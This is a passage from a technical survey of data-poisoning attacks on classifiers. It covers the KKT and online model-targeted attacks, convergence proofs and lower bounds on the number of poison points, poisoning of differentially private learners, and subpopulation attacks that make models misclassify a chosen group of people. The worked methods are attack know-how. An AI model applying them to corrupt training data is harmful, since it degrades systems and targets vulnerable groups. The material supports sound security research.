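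In the toy example, the regulariser supplies all the curvature between $w = -1$ and $w = 1$. If it is ten times weaker, so that $\lambda = 0.01$, about 101 copies of the point whose input times label is −1 are enough to reach the target of −0.5. But 100 copies give a weight of 0 and 102 give about −0.99, so one copy too few or too many moves the weight by about 0.5. With $\lambda = 0.1$, going from 110 to 111 copies moved it by less than 0.05. To reach the target with this few copies, the attacker needs to know the size of the clean dataset and the strength of the regulariser accurately.

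The convex search can't correct these problems, because it guarantees only the smallest leftover gradient for the chosen target, number of points and split. The attacker has to train a model on the poison to find out what it does. If that model falls short, the attacker can add more points or choose another target and solve again, but the method gives no rule for doing so. Suya and colleagues later compared the KKT attack with their own and found that the KKT attack did not reliably approach the target. They suggested that it often uses too few points to match the target exactly.

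## Adding points one at a time with a convergence proof, 2020 to 2021

The KKT attack needs the number of poison points as an input, and an attacker who guesses wrong has to run it again. In 2021, Suya and colleagues published an attack that removes this requirement by adding poison points one at a time until the model is close enough to the target. Theirs was also the first model-targeted attack with a proof that the model approaches the target as points are added, provided the training loss is convex and suitably regularised.

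### Retrain, search, add

The attacker starts with a target model $\theta_p$ and an empty poison set, then repeats three steps:

1. Train a model $\theta_t$ on the clean points and the poison points found so far, using the victim's loss and regulariser.
2. Find the admissible point where the loss of $\theta_t$ exceeds the loss of $\theta_p$ by the largest amount:

$$(x^*, y^*) = \arg\max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal F}\; \ell(\theta_t; x, y) - \ell(\theta_p; x, y)$$

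3. Add this point to the poison set.

The target model fits the new point much better than the current model does, so adding the point raises the current model's training loss relative to the target's. Over many rounds, this moves the minimum of the training loss towards the target.

The procedure resembles the min-max attack of Steinhardt and colleagues, which also adds one point per round and which Suya and colleagues name as their inspiration. The min-max attack picks the point with the highest loss under the current model, while this procedure first subtracts the point's loss under the target model, which steers training toward the target.

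The attacker can stop after adding a fixed number of points, once the model makes enough errors, or once the largest loss gap falls below a threshold. Suya and colleagues mostly use the loss-gap threshold. The order in which the attacker finds the points doesn't matter, because the victim shuffles the data before training.

Suya and colleagues describe both their attack and the KKT attack as very efficient, although theirs retrains the model in every round and the KKT attack does not. They note that a typical laptop can run all of their experiments. On MNIST 1–7, they also tried adding two copies of each point per round, which roughly halved the running time and lowered the attack's success by at most 0.7%.

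### Distance measured in losses

The quantity that the attacker maximises in the search step also serves as the measure of progress. The loss-based distance from model $\theta_1$ to model $\theta_2$ is

$$D(\theta_1, \theta_2) = \max_{(x,y)\in\mathcal F}\; \ell(\theta_1; x, y) - \ell(\theta_2; x, y)$$

If this number is small in both directions, the two models have nearly the same loss on every admissible point, so they behave almost identically. The distance depends on the direction. With the hinge loss and one input between −1 and 1, as in the toy dataset, a model with weight 3 has a loss of 4 on the worst mislabelled point, and a model with weight 1 has a loss of 2. The distance from the first to the second is therefore 2. In the other direction, the largest gap is only 0.67, at a correctly labelled point with an input of a third.

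For the hinge loss, a small loss-based distance also means similar weights. If the absolute weights of each model sum to at most $r$ and the distance is $\epsilon$, then the absolute differences between their weights sum to at most $r\epsilon$. The proof constructs an input for which the differences between the two weight vectors all add up instead of cancelling, so it assumes such an input is allowed.

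The theorem also needs a definition of a sensible target. Suya and colleagues call a model attainable if some training set, drawn from anywhere in the input space, makes it the only minimum of the regularised loss. This training set can be any size and need not include the clean data, so the definition does not specify how many points an attacker would have to add to a particular clean dataset.

Some models fail even this test. In the toy setting with the hinge loss and $\lambda = 0.1$, no data can produce a weight of −4. The regulariser pulls that weight towards zero with a force of 0.4. Only points that still have a loss can push the other way, and at a weight of −4 their inputs can be at most 0.25 in size, so each pushes with a force of at most 0.25.

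### The toy dataset, round by round

The earlier KKT example used a target weight of −0.5 on the toy dataset, with the hinge loss, $\lambda = 0.1$ and inputs between −1 and 1. The online attack can start from the same target even when the number of points needed is not known in advance.

The clean model has $w = 1$. On a point whose input times label is −1, the clean model's loss is 2 and the target's is 0.5, a gap of 1.5. No admissible point has a larger gap, so the attacker adds this one and retrains. The attacker chooses the same point every round as long as $w$ stays above −0.5, and in that range the loss-based distance is $w + 0.5$.

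| Poison points added | Poison ratio | Weight after retraining | Distance to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 81 | up to 0.81 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 110 | 1.10 | −0.48 | 0.02 |

As in the earlier example, the weight doesn't move for the first 81 rounds. The attack continues anyway because its search compares losses, which still differ by 1.5. It doesn't need a gradient showing how the trained model responds to the poison.

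All the errors appear at 101 copies, when the distance to the target is still 0.45. The next nine or ten copies bring the model close to the target but cause no more errors.

### The proof

The convergence proof treats the attack as an online learning game, where a learner picks a model in each round and then receives a loss function. In one strategy, follow-the-leader, the learner always picks the model with the smallest total loss over all previous rounds.

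Suya and colleagues choose the loss functions so that this strategy coincides with the attacker's retraining. The first function, $\ell_0$, is the total loss on the $n$ clean points plus $n\lambda R(\theta)$, where $R(\theta) = \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2$. Each later function, $\ell_j$, is the loss on the $j$-th poison point plus $\lambda R(\theta)$. Their sum is the victim's training loss multiplied by the number of points, so the leader in each round is exactly the model that retraining produces. The first leader, $\theta_1$, is the clean model $\theta_c$, and $\theta_j$ is the model trained with $j-1$ poison points.

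Let $\alpha(T)$ be an upper limit on the regret after $T$ poison points, that is, on the learner's excess loss over the best single model in hindsight. The target can't do better than the best single model, so the successive models' total loss exceeds the target's by at most $\alpha(T)$. The attacker chose each poison point to maximise the loss gap, which makes the gap in round $j$ equal to the loss-based distance $D(\theta_j, \theta_p)$. Moving the clean data to the right-hand side gives

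$$\sum_{j=1}^{T}\Big[D(\theta_j,\theta_p) + \lambda\big(R(\theta_j) - R(\theta_p)\big)\Big] \;\le\; \alpha(T) + K$$

$$K = L(\theta_p; D_c) - L(\theta_c; D_c) + n\lambda\big(R(\theta_p) - R(\theta_c)\big)$$

where $L$ is here the summed loss without the regulariser. The constant $K$ measures how strongly the clean data favour the clean model over the target, and it doesn't depend on the poison.

The regulariser terms on the left can be negative when the target has large weights. A separate lemma shows that they can't cancel the distance completely if the target is attainable: the expression in square brackets is at least $\gamma D(\theta_j, \theta_p)$ for some positive constant $\gamma$. The rest is averaging. If $T$ distances have a limited sum, the smallest of them can't exceed the average, so

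$$\min_{1\le j\le T} D(\theta_j,\theta_p) \;\le\; \frac{\alpha(T) + K}{\gamma\, T}$$

What remains is to show that regret grows more slowly than $T$. The regulariser gives the training loss a minimum amount of curvature everywhere, a property called strong convexity, and this curvature accumulates with every point. By round $j$ the training set holds about $n+j$ points, so one more point can shift the minimum by only about $1/(n+j)$. If the loss also has a bounded slope $G$, the regret is at most

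$$\frac{G^2}{2\lambda}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\frac{1}{n+j}$$

which grows like the logarithm of $T$. The distance to the target therefore shrinks at a rate of order $\log T / T$.

Strong convexity is essential because without it, as Suya and colleagues note, the model can change drastically from one round to the next and the attack may never converge. In the toy example without a regulariser, increasing the number of copies from 99 to 101 moves the weight from 1 to −1. The target of −0.5 is also unattainable there, because no data with inputs between −1 and 1 make it the only minimum.

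The theorem also explains why some targets require more poisoning points than others. A target with a low loss on the clean data has a small $K$, which allows faster convergence. Suya and colleagues confirmed in experiments that targets with equal error but lower clean loss required fewer points.

The bound is a poor forecast of how many points an attack will use. In the toy example, $K$ is 146.25, which combines a clean loss of 150 for the target, a clean loss of zero for the clean model, and a regulariser difference of −3.75. The constant $\gamma$ is 0.95, and the regret after 110 rounds is at most about 4.5. The theorem then guarantees a distance of about 1.4, barely below the starting distance of 1.5, although the closest model by that point is within 0.07. The theorem guarantees a distance of 0.1 only after about 1,700 poison points, while the attack gets there with 109. Suya and colleagues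 also prove a lower bound on the number of points any attack needs, which is a more useful benchmark.

### Where the statement and the proof differ

The averaging step guarantees that one of the models produced along the way is close to the target, but not necessarily the last one. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks*, a 2020 preprint of the same work, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues claimed closeness "after T steps" in the theorem. The published wording is "after at most T steps", which fits the proof because the attacker may have to stop early.

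The difference shows up on the toy dataset as soon as the attack overshoots. With 111 mislabelled copies, the weight is −0.521, which is 0.021 from the target. The search then picks a correctly labelled point to pull the weight back up, but the next model's weight is −0.472, which is slightly further from the target, at 0.028. These swings shrink as the training set grows. One point moves the weight by about 0.05 when the set holds 211 points and by about 0.01 when it holds 1,000. An attacker loses little in practice, because the search step gives the distance in every round and the attacker can keep the best poison set so far.

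A second discrepancy concerns the constant $K$. The theorem in the main text, in both the preprint and the published paper, has only the difference in clean loss in the numerator. The proof in the preprint's appendix also includes the regulariser term $n\lambda(R(\theta_p) - R(\theta_c))$. When the target has smaller weights than the clean model, as in the toy example, this term is negative, so the shorter formula is still a valid bound but slightly loose. When the target has larger weights, the shorter formula gives a value that is slightly too small. The rate is unaffected because the missing term doesn't grow with $T$.

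The preprint's abstract gives a slower rate than the theorem, with a distance "inversely proportional to the square root of the number of poisoning points". At 10,000 points, $1/\sqrt T$ is 0.01, while the theorem's $\log T/T$ is about 0.0009. The square root may be left over from a more general argument, since a regret of order $\sqrt T$ would give that rate and the appendix mentions such a regret as sufficient for convergence. Suya and colleagues dropped the sentence from the published abstract, and their conference slides give the rate as $\log T/T$.

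The published theorem also requires the target to remain attainable when the regulariser is stronger than the victim's by some factor $1+\delta$. This seems to repair a small gap in the preprint, where the proof shows that a certain ratio exceeds $\lambda$ for every competing model, but not that it does so by a fixed margin across all of them. Without that margin, $\gamma$ could be zero and the bound would be vacuous. With the added condition, the same argument gives $\gamma \ge \delta/(1+\delta)$. In the toy example, the target of −0.5 stays attainable until the regulariser is 20 times as strong, which is where the value of 0.95 comes from.

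### Finding the next point

The proof assumes that the attacker finds the admissible point with the largest loss gap. This is easy for the hinge loss, because the gap between two hinge losses is piecewise linear in the features, with pieces that meet where one model's margin reaches 1. If the admissible inputs form a convex set, a standard solver can find the exact maximum on each piece. The attacker does this for every piece and each label, then keeps the point with the largest gap.

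For the logistic loss, the gap is one curved function minus another, so it can have several peaks. Suppose the current weight is 3, the target weight is 1, and inputs up to 10 in size are allowed. At the best point, the input times the label is −10 and the gap is 20. But a search that starts from a correctly labelled point with an input of 2 climbs towards an input of 10 instead, where the gap is just below zero.

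Suya and colleagues therefore search for poison points for logistic regression by running a gradient method from several random starting positions, and accept an approximate answer. If the gap they find is always at least a fixed fraction of the true maximum, a similar convergence guarantee still holds. Nobody can check that condition without knowing the true maximum, so the evidence that the attack converges for logistic regression is mainly experimental.

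### Against the KKT attack

Suya and colleagues compared the two attacks' effect on overall test error on MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish. The clean models had test errors of about 1% on MNIST 1–7 and about 1.5% on Dogfish. Using a heuristic from Koh and colleagues, they built target models with roughly 5%, 10% or 15% error on MNIST 1–7 and 10%, 20% or 30% on Dogfish. They ran the online attack until the model came within a chosen loss-based distance of the target, then gave the KKT attack the same target and number of points.

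| Victim and data | Target's error | Poison points | Poison ratio | Error, online attack | Error, KKT attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, MNIST 1–7 | 6.0% | 1,737 | 0.13 | 5.4% | 5.7% |
| | 11.2% | 5,458 | 0.42 | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| | 16.7% | 6,192 | 0.48 | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| SVM, Dogfish | 10.7% | 32 | 0.02 | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| | 21.7% | 89 | 0.05 | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| | 32.8% | 169 | 0.09 | 28.3% | 28.2% |
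| Logistic, MNIST 1–7 | 5.3% | 756 | 0.06 | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| | 11.0% | 2,113 | 0.16 | 9.6% | 3.6% |
| | 15.5% | 3,907 | 0.30 | 12.9% | 2.9% |
| Logistic, Dogfish | 11.0% | 62 | 0.03 | 11.0% | 1.2% |
| | 20.5% | 120 | 0.07 | 19.3% | 0.5% |
| | 32.7% | 181 | 0.10 | 27.5% | 0.5% |

On SVMs, the online attack and the KKT attack do about the same damage, except that the KKT attack does more for the most damaging MNIST target, where its model makes more errors than the target itself. The online attack is better at approaching the target. For the 10% target on MNIST 1–7, it steadily reduced both the loss-based distance and the Euclidean distance between the weights, while the KKT attack did not converge reliably. On Dogfish, the KKT attack converged, but more slowly. An attacker who only cares about the error rate gains little from getting closer to the target on SVMs.

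The KKT attack mostly fails on logistic regression. In its two strongest results on MNIST 1–7, it raises the error from 0.9% to between 3% and 4%, and on Dogfish the poisoned models usually make fewer errors than the clean one. Both attacks face non-convex problems here, but Suya and colleagues report that the online attack's problem is much easier to optimise. The KKT attack has to make the gradients of all its poison points cancel a fixed vector, while the online attack only looks for one good point at a time and can correct a poor choice in the next round.

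With the 15% target on MNIST 1–7, most of the increase in the SVM's error came late in the attack. The error was only 2.7% after 60% of the points, then rose to 7.3% after 80% and 14.1% at the end. The toy model similarly stays put for 81 rounds and then moves quickly. An attacker with a limited supply of points would have done better with the 10% target, which produced an error of 7.9% with about 2,180 points, than with the 15% target, which had produced only 1.9% with about 2,480.

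These poison ratios are well above the 0.03 limit that Koh and colleagues consider realistic, except for the easiest Dogfish targets. In the Dogfish experiments, the classifier works on 2,048 features that a neural network extracts from each picture. The attacker chooses these features directly, but a real attacker would have to supply a picture that produces them.

The victims in these tests don't filter their data either. Koh and colleagues designed the KKT attack to get past filters, so its strongest results come from a harder setting than this one. Suya and colleagues leave defences to future work. They expect that a filter would limit which poison points an attacker can choose, so the attacker would need more of them.

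### Against attacks without a target

On MNIST 1–7, the online attack also did more damage than several objective-driven attacks. Suya and colleagues used a target model with 15% error, chosen for its low loss on the clean data. At a poison ratio of 0.05, the online attack raised an SVM's error to 3.8%, compared with 3.0% for the min-max attack. At a ratio of 0.30, the errors were 15.7% and 7.1%. Two gradient-ascent attacks did not raise the error above 3.2% at any ratio.

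For the comparison, Suya and colleagues removed the parts meant to evade filters from the min-max attack and one gradient attack, and clipped the poison to valid pixel values. They also repeated each point of the other gradient attack 100 times to save computation, and it still took three days. These changes make the exact margins uncertain, but the min-max attack, the strongest competitor, is far behind at a ratio of 0.30. The result supports the argument that first choosing a good target and then approaching it reliably can work better than optimising the harm directly.

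### Outside convex models

The theorem does not cover neural networks, but in a preliminary test Suya and colleagues attacked a small three-layer network on MNIST 1–7, aiming to make it classify images of the digit 1 as 7. At first, the results varied so much with the batch size and the initial weights that they switched to training on the whole dataset at once and fixed the initial weights.

Even then, the largest loss gap dropped sharply within a few rounds, but the network's accuracy on the digit 1, which the attacker wanted to reduce, fell by less than 2% at poison ratios up to 0.55. For a linear SVM, by contrast, a small loss-based distance means that the induced model's weights are close to the target's. A modified version of the attack later worked on the same type of neural network, but remained unstable on convolutional networks, the standard design for images.

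## The minimum number of poison points for a given target, 2019 to 2021

The convergence theorem guarantees that the online attack gets close to its target, but another attack might do so with fewer points. Suya and colleagues therefore also proved a lower bound on the number of poison points any attack needs to make training produce a given target.

### The cost of a bad fit

Training returns the model with the lowest regularised loss on the combined data. If another model fits the clean data better than the target does, the poison points have to make up the difference in loss. Each poison point can contribute only a limited amount, so dividing the difference by that limit gives a minimum number of points.

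To make this exact, suppose that $m$ poison points make training produce the target $\theta_p$, and let $\theta$ be any rival. The target's total loss on the combined data can't exceed the rival's. With the clean data on one side and the poison on the other, this means

$$L(\theta_p; D_c) - L(\theta; D_c) + n\lambda\big(R(\theta_p) - R(\theta)\big) \;\le\; \sum_{D_p}\Big[\ell(\theta;\tilde x,\tilde y) - \ell(\theta_p;\tilde x,\tilde y) + \lambda\big(R(\theta) - R(\theta_p)\big)\Big]$$

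with $L$, $n$ and $R$ as in the convergence proof. No loss difference on the right can exceed $D(\theta,\theta_p)$, the loss-based distance from the rival to the target. Therefore

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{L(\theta_p; D_c) - L(\theta; D_c) + n\lambda\big(R(\theta_p) - R(\theta)\big)}{D(\theta,\theta_p) + \lambda\big(R(\theta) - R(\theta_p)\big)}$$

The denominator is positive if the target is attainable. The regulariser appears in both the numerator and the denominator because its total weight grows with every point the attacker adds. If the target has smaller weights than the rival, the regulariser lowers the numerator and raises the denominator, and both changes help the attacker.

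The inequality holds for every rival, so the attacker needs at least as many poison points as the highest value any rival gives. The proof doesn't use convexity, and Suya and colleagues state in their conference slides that the theorem applies to any loss function. The proof does assume that training finds the global minimum, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

### Which rival to use

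The toy dataset shows how much the choice of rival matters. The victim again uses the hinge loss with $\lambda = 0.1$, inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the target is $w = -0.5$.

The obvious model to compare with the target is the clean model, $w = 1$. The numerator is then 146.25, the same as the constant $K$ in the convergence proof. The denominator is the loss gap of 1.5 plus 0.0375 from the regulariser. The bound is 146.25/1.5375, or about 95.1, so the attacker needs at least 96 poison points.

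For any rival $w$ between −0.5 and 1, the formula simplifies to

$$\frac{100 + 5(0.5 - w)}{1 - 0.05(0.5 - w)}$$

| Rival's weight | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95.1 |
| 0.5 | 100 |
| 0 | 105.1 |
| −0.4 | 109.4 |
| approaching −0.5 | 110.5 |

The last value equals the exact requirement from the KKT example, $105/0.95$. When the rival is very close to the target, the loss differences reduce to slopes, so the bound compares the gradient of the clean-data loss at the target with the largest opposing gradient that one poison point can supply. The KKT example uses the same calculation.

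The same pattern holds for any convex loss. If a rival model gives a positive bound, moving it in a straight line towards the target never lowers the bound, because the numerator shrinks at most in proportion to the distance between the two models and the denominator shrinks at least in proportion to it.

In a model with many weights, a rival can approach the target from many directions, and the attacker needs enough points for the direction that requires the most. If the admissible set is closed and bounded, checking every direction gives the exact number needed, apart from rounding to whole points. Lu and colleagues later worked directly with gradients at the target, so they did not need a rival.

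The bound also depends on the admissible set, because larger inputs allow larger loss gaps. Suya and colleagues note that the bound falls to zero if the loss gap is unlimited, and that such an attacker may need only a few points, or even one. In the toy example, unlimited inputs make the loss gap unlimited for the rival $w = 1$ but not for rivals between −0.5 and 0. For those, the gap is largest at an input of size 2, because with larger inputs the target's loss stays at zero while the rival's falls. These rivals give a bound of 53.8 even if inputs have no limit, and 54 mislabelled points of size 2 do produce $w = -0.5$. A single point can therefore ruin the model when inputs are unlimited, but reaching the exact target still takes 54 points.

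### Models close to the target

An attacker may accept a model near the target, which can take fewer poison points. Computing the exact minimum would mean finding the best rival for every nearby model, then taking the nearby model with the lowest bound. That is hard, so Suya and colleagues derive a simpler formula that holds for all nearby models at once.

Let $\kappa$ be the largest amount by which the target's loss can exceed a nearby model's loss on any admissible point, and let $R^*$ be an upper limit on the regulariser $R$. Then

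$$m \;\ge\; \frac{L(\theta_p; D_c) - L(\theta; D_c) - n\lambda R^* - n\kappa}{D(\theta,\theta_p) + \lambda R^* + \kappa}$$

The nearby model's loss on each clean point may be up to $\kappa$ lower than the target's, which reduces the loss the poison has to offset. Each poison point may also offset up to $\kappa$ more.

The attack measures distance from the induced model to the target, while $\kappa$ measures it from the target to the induced model. For the hinge loss, $\kappa$ is at most the attack's distance multiplied by two limits, one on the sum of the absolute weights and one on the sum of the absolute inputs. In the toy example both limits can be 1, so a model within 0.1 of the target has $\kappa = 0.1$.

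With $R^* = 0.5$, which covers all weights between −1 and 1, the rival $w = 1$ gives a lower bound of 82 poison points, while the actual number is 109. Without a known limit on the weights, an SVM still has $R^* \le 1/\lambda$, because a model with all weights at zero has a hinge loss of 1 on each point. Using that general limit reduces the bound to 16 points. Suya and colleagues point out that better limits on the regulariser would tighten the result.

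The end of their proof subtracts $\kappa$ in the denominator where it should add it. In the toy example, this error would raise the bound from 82 to 94. Only the plus sign follows from the preceding inequality, and the statement of the result also uses it.

### Bounds on real data

In their experiments, Suya and colleagues instead applied the exact-target formula to the model induced by the online attack. They first ran the attack towards the original target to get this induced model. They then ran it again with the induced model as the target, computed a bound using each intermediate model as a rival, and kept the highest one.

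They did this for linear SVMs on the image datasets MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish, and on Adult, which has 15,682 training records labelled by whether a person's income is low or high. On Adult, each original target model misclassified everyone in one cluster of low-income people.

| Data and original target | Points used | Lower bound | Bound as share of points used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, first cluster | 1,866 | 1,667 | 89% |
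| Adult, second cluster | 2,097 | 1,831 | 87% |
| Adult, third cluster | 2,163 | 1,863 | 86% |
| MNIST 1–7, 5% error | 1,737 | 874 | 50% |
| MNIST 1–7, 10% error | 5,458 | 3,850 | 71% |
| MNIST 1–7, 15% error | 6,192 | 4,904 | 79% |
| Dogfish, 10% error | 32 | 15 | 47% |
| Dogfish, 20% error | 89 | 45 | 51% |
| Dogfish, 30% error | 169 | 83 | 49% |

On Adult, no attack could produce the same induced models with far fewer poison points. For the first cluster, an attack could use at most 199 fewer points, or 11%. On Dogfish and for the 5% target on MNIST 1–7, the bounds do not rule out an attack that uses about half as many points.

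The bounds also show that an attacker limited to a small share of poison points can't produce some of these models. At a poison ratio of 0.03, the limit that Koh and colleagues consider realistic, an attacker could add about 470 points to Adult, 390 to MNIST 1–7 and 54 to Dogfish. That is too few to produce any of the Adult or MNIST models in the table, or the most damaging Dogfish model. A filter that removes no clean data wouldn't make these models easier to produce, because it can only restrict which points the attacker can use.

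However, these numbers apply to the induced models. The original targets may require more or fewer poison points, and a different model that does the same damage might require fewer.

### The attack or the bound

If the bound is well below the number of points used, the slides list two possible reasons: either the attack wastes points or the bound is too low. On MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish, the computed bound peaked partway through the second run and then declined. Since running the attack for longer would not raise the bound, Suya and colleagues conclude that the bound may already be tight and that the attack is more likely the cause of the gap.

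That conclusion seems too strong. The peak shows only that the later models in this run were worse rivals. Because the hinge loss is convex, moving the best rival straight towards the target could raise the bound further, and so could rivals from other directions. Some of the gap may therefore come from the choice of rivals.

Suya and colleagues also calculated lower bounds for the models that the KKT attack induced on MNIST 1–7 with the same numbers of points. The bounds were 856, 4,058 and 5,031, so the gaps between the bounds and the numbers of points used are similar. These bounds don't show that either attack is close to optimal on this dataset.

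They reported no bounds for logistic regression, because the denominator requires the true maximum loss gap and their gradient search may stop at a smaller one. The attack can still work with a smaller gap, but using it in the bound makes the denominator too small and the result too high. If the search found only half of the true gap, the bound without a regulariser would double and might exceed the number of points an attack needs.

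An overestimate of the gap still gives a valid lower bound, but a weaker one. The logistic loss never changes faster than the margin, so the gap can't exceed the largest difference between the two models' margins on an admissible input. This difference is easy to compute when inputs have simple limits. In the toy example with the logistic loss, no regulariser and a target of −0.5, using it gives a lower bound of 63 points, while the attacker actually needs 165.

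### A bound for private learners

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, had already proved a lower bound for attacks with a target model, but only for victims that train with differential privacy. Differential privacy protects the people in a dataset by limiting the influence of any one record. The learner adds random noise to its training objective or to the finished weights. Changing one record can then multiply the probability of any set of models by at most $e^\eta$, where a smaller $\eta$ means stronger privacy.

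Because the trained model is random, the attacker tries to minimise an expected cost. For a target model, the cost is half the squared distance between the trained weights and the target. The expected cost can be written as an integral of probabilities, namely the probability that the cost exceeds each possible value. One changed record can therefore divide it by at most $e^\eta$, and $m$ changed records by at most $e^{m\eta}$. To divide the expected cost by $\tau$, the attacker must change at least

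$$m \;\ge\; \frac{\ln \tau}{\eta}$$

records. With $\eta = 0.1$, halving the cost takes at least 7 changes and reducing it to 1% takes at least 47. No number of changes can reduce it to zero.

Unlike Suya and colleagues, Ma and colleagues let the attacker alter and delete records as well as add them. Their bound also ignores how well the target fits the clean data and how large the dataset is, so it is easy to calculate but is the same for easy and difficult targets at the same expected distance. On MNIST 1–7, 47 records would be less than 0.4% of the training set.

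It also doesn't apply to ordinary SVM training, which is deterministic. If changing one record produces a different model, the probability of the new model jumps from 0 to 1, and no finite $\eta$ allows that. A defender can obtain the guarantee by adding noise, but Suya and colleagues object that this makes the model less useful.

Many private learners use a weaker form of the guarantee, which allows a probability $\delta$ on top of the factor $e^\eta$. For these learners, Ma and colleagues' bound applies only if the cost has an upper limit, and it no longer rules out a cost of zero. With $\eta = 0.1$, $\delta = 10^{-5}$ and a clean cost at half of its upper limit, the minimum number of changes given by the bound is never more than 86, even for an attacker who wants to reach the target exactly.

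Ma and colleagues attacked a private logistic regression trained on 317 two-dimensional points, with $\eta = 0.1$ and a target of (2.6, 0). The bound allowed ten changed points to reduce the expected cost by up to 63%, but their attack did not reduce it significantly, leaving it at 3.43. Changing all 317 points lowered it to 1.20. They suggest that the attack may be too weak, or that the bound may be loose because it uses only the privacy guarantee and ignores how the victim learns. The cost approached the bound when they weakened the privacy to $\eta = 0.5$ and let the attacker change 100 points.

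## Targets that harm one group or widen group disparities, 2019 to 2023

In the lower-bound experiments, each target model for the Adult dataset had high error on one cluster of people, while the target models for MNIST and Dogfish had high error overall. The search for poison points was the same in both cases.

The toy dataset can't show harm to a single group as it stands, because a model with one weight gets all 100 points right or all of them wrong. Suppose that ten of the points with input −1 and label −1 form a group, and that a second input equals 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. The model then has a second weight, $v$, for group membership. With the hinge loss and $\lambda = 0.1$, clean training gives $w = 1$ and $v = 0$. The attacker adds points that look exactly like group members but carry the label +1. Between 10 and 37 copies, training leaves $w$ at 1 and gives

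$$v = \frac{10(m-10)}{100+m}$$

where $m$ is the number of copies. At 23 copies $v$ passes 1, and the model gets all ten members wrong and the other 90 points right. Flipping the original toy model took 101 copies. The group attack is cheaper because its target fits most of the clean data perfectly. The target's total hinge loss on the clean points is about 11, compared with just over 100 for the mildest one-weight model that gets everyone wrong.

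### Attacks on a subpopulation

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, developed this kind of harm into a general attack, following a workshop paper from 2019. The attacker picks a rule $s(x)$ that equals 1 for members of the chosen group and 0 for everyone else. If $f_c$ is the classifier trained on clean data and $f_p$ the one trained on poisoned data, the damage to the group is

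$$\Pr[f_p(x)\neq y \mid s(x)=1] - \Pr[f_c(x)\neq y \mid s(x)=1]$$

The same difference for $s(x)=0$ is the collateral damage, which the attacker wants to keep near zero. The attack is targeted if the group is a single input and indiscriminate if the group is everybody. Both quantities are measured on new data, so the attack has to work on members of the group whom the attacker has never seen.

Jagielski and colleagues propose two ways to define a group. FeatureMatch selects everyone with certain recorded attributes, such as a combination of race, gender and education. ClusterMatch does not need these annotations. The attacker trains a neural network on similar data, represents each example by the values in one of the network's inner layers, and clusters the examples with a standard algorithm. The attacker can then choose a cluster that looks easy to attack as the target group.

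Their basic attack has no target model. The attacker takes examples that belong to the group, gives them all the same wrong label and adds them to the training set. The attack size $\alpha$ is the number of added points divided by the size of the group, so $\alpha = 1$ means one poison point per member. The attacker sees a separate sample from the same source as the training data, but not the training data itself. This assumes much less than Suya and colleagues, who give the attacker full knowledge.

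On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, a large pretrained network that was retrained in full lost 74 percentage points of accuracy on the most vulnerable of 100 clusters at $\alpha = 1$. Its accuracy fell by an average of 62 points across the five worst clusters and by about 1.3 points on the remaining images. A smaller network lost only 33 points on its five worst clusters. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more boundaries specific to one subgroup, which would make it easier to change the predictions for that group alone.

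These results are for the worst clusters, so they apply to an attacker who knows which groups are vulnerable. Some seem to rest on very few test images. On UTKFace, a dataset of faces labelled by gender, the worst cluster for one model lost 22.2% at $\alpha = 1$ and 55.6% at $\alpha = 2$, which match two and five errors out of nine images.

### Three clusters of the Adult dataset

Suya and colleagues gave the same kind of attacker a target model. They divided the Adult records into 20 clusters and kept only the low-income people in each. They chose the three clusters where the clean model had the highest test accuracy, 100% in each. The target model for each cluster misclassified every member as high-income.

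As on MNIST 1–7 and Dogfish, the KKT attack received the same target and number of points as the online attack. The last two columns give the accuracy remaining on the cluster, so lower numbers mean a more successful attack.

| Victim and cluster | Poison points | Poison ratio | Accuracy left, online attack | Accuracy left, KKT attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, first | 1,866 | 0.12 | 0.5% | 15.4% |
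| SVM, second | 2,097 | 0.13 | 0.0% | 6.9% |
| SVM, third | 2,163 | 0.14 | 0.3% | 20.3% |
| Logistic, first | 2,005 | 0.13 | 0.4% | 24.3% |
| Logistic, second | 1,630 | 0.10 | 0.5% | 95.8% |
| Logistic, third | 2,428 | 0.15 | 0.6% | 60.2% |

The online attack nearly always succeeds, while the KKT attack barely affects the second cluster when the victim is a logistic regression. For SVMs, the final column understates the KKT attack's strength. With 80% of the points, the KKT attack cut accuracy on the first cluster to 1.1%, compared with 2.7% for the online attack, but its result got worse with more points. An attacker who ran it with several different numbers of points and kept the best result would have done well.

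The totals in the table also overstate how much poison the harm requires, because the online attack kept adding points after most of the damage was done. For the second cluster, 60% of the points (about 1,260) cut the SVM's accuracy on the cluster to 0.7%. For the third, a fifth of the points (about 430) cut it to 24.3%, at a poison ratio of just under 0.03, which is within Koh and colleagues' limit. On MNIST 1–7, by contrast, most of the damage from the 15% target came in the last part of the attack. How much harm a partial attack does depends on which errors appear first on the way to the target.

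Even so, these attacks are large relative to the groups. The average cluster has about 780 training records, including those of high-income people. Label flipping on neural networks did a lot of damage with about one poison point per group member. One likely reason for the difference is that a linear model has only one boundary, so to move a cluster to the other side, the attacker often has to outweigh the training records outside it.

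### Why some groups cost less to harm

Rose, Suya and Evans (2023), in *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, measured how difficult thousands of groups are to attack. They define difficulty as the smallest poison ratio that makes a linear SVM misclassify at least half of the group. They had first tried to make the model misclassify the entire group, but a few outliers often determined how much poison was needed.

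Nobody can compute that smallest ratio directly, so Rose and colleagues estimated it by running many attacks. For each group, they built target models with 50% to 100% error on that group and ran the online attack towards each one. They then reran the attack with the induced models as targets, and also tried the KKT attack at five smaller sizes. The smallest successful poison set always came from the online attack. On the synthetic data, 30% of the best sets came from the second run, compared with three of 2,736 on Adult.

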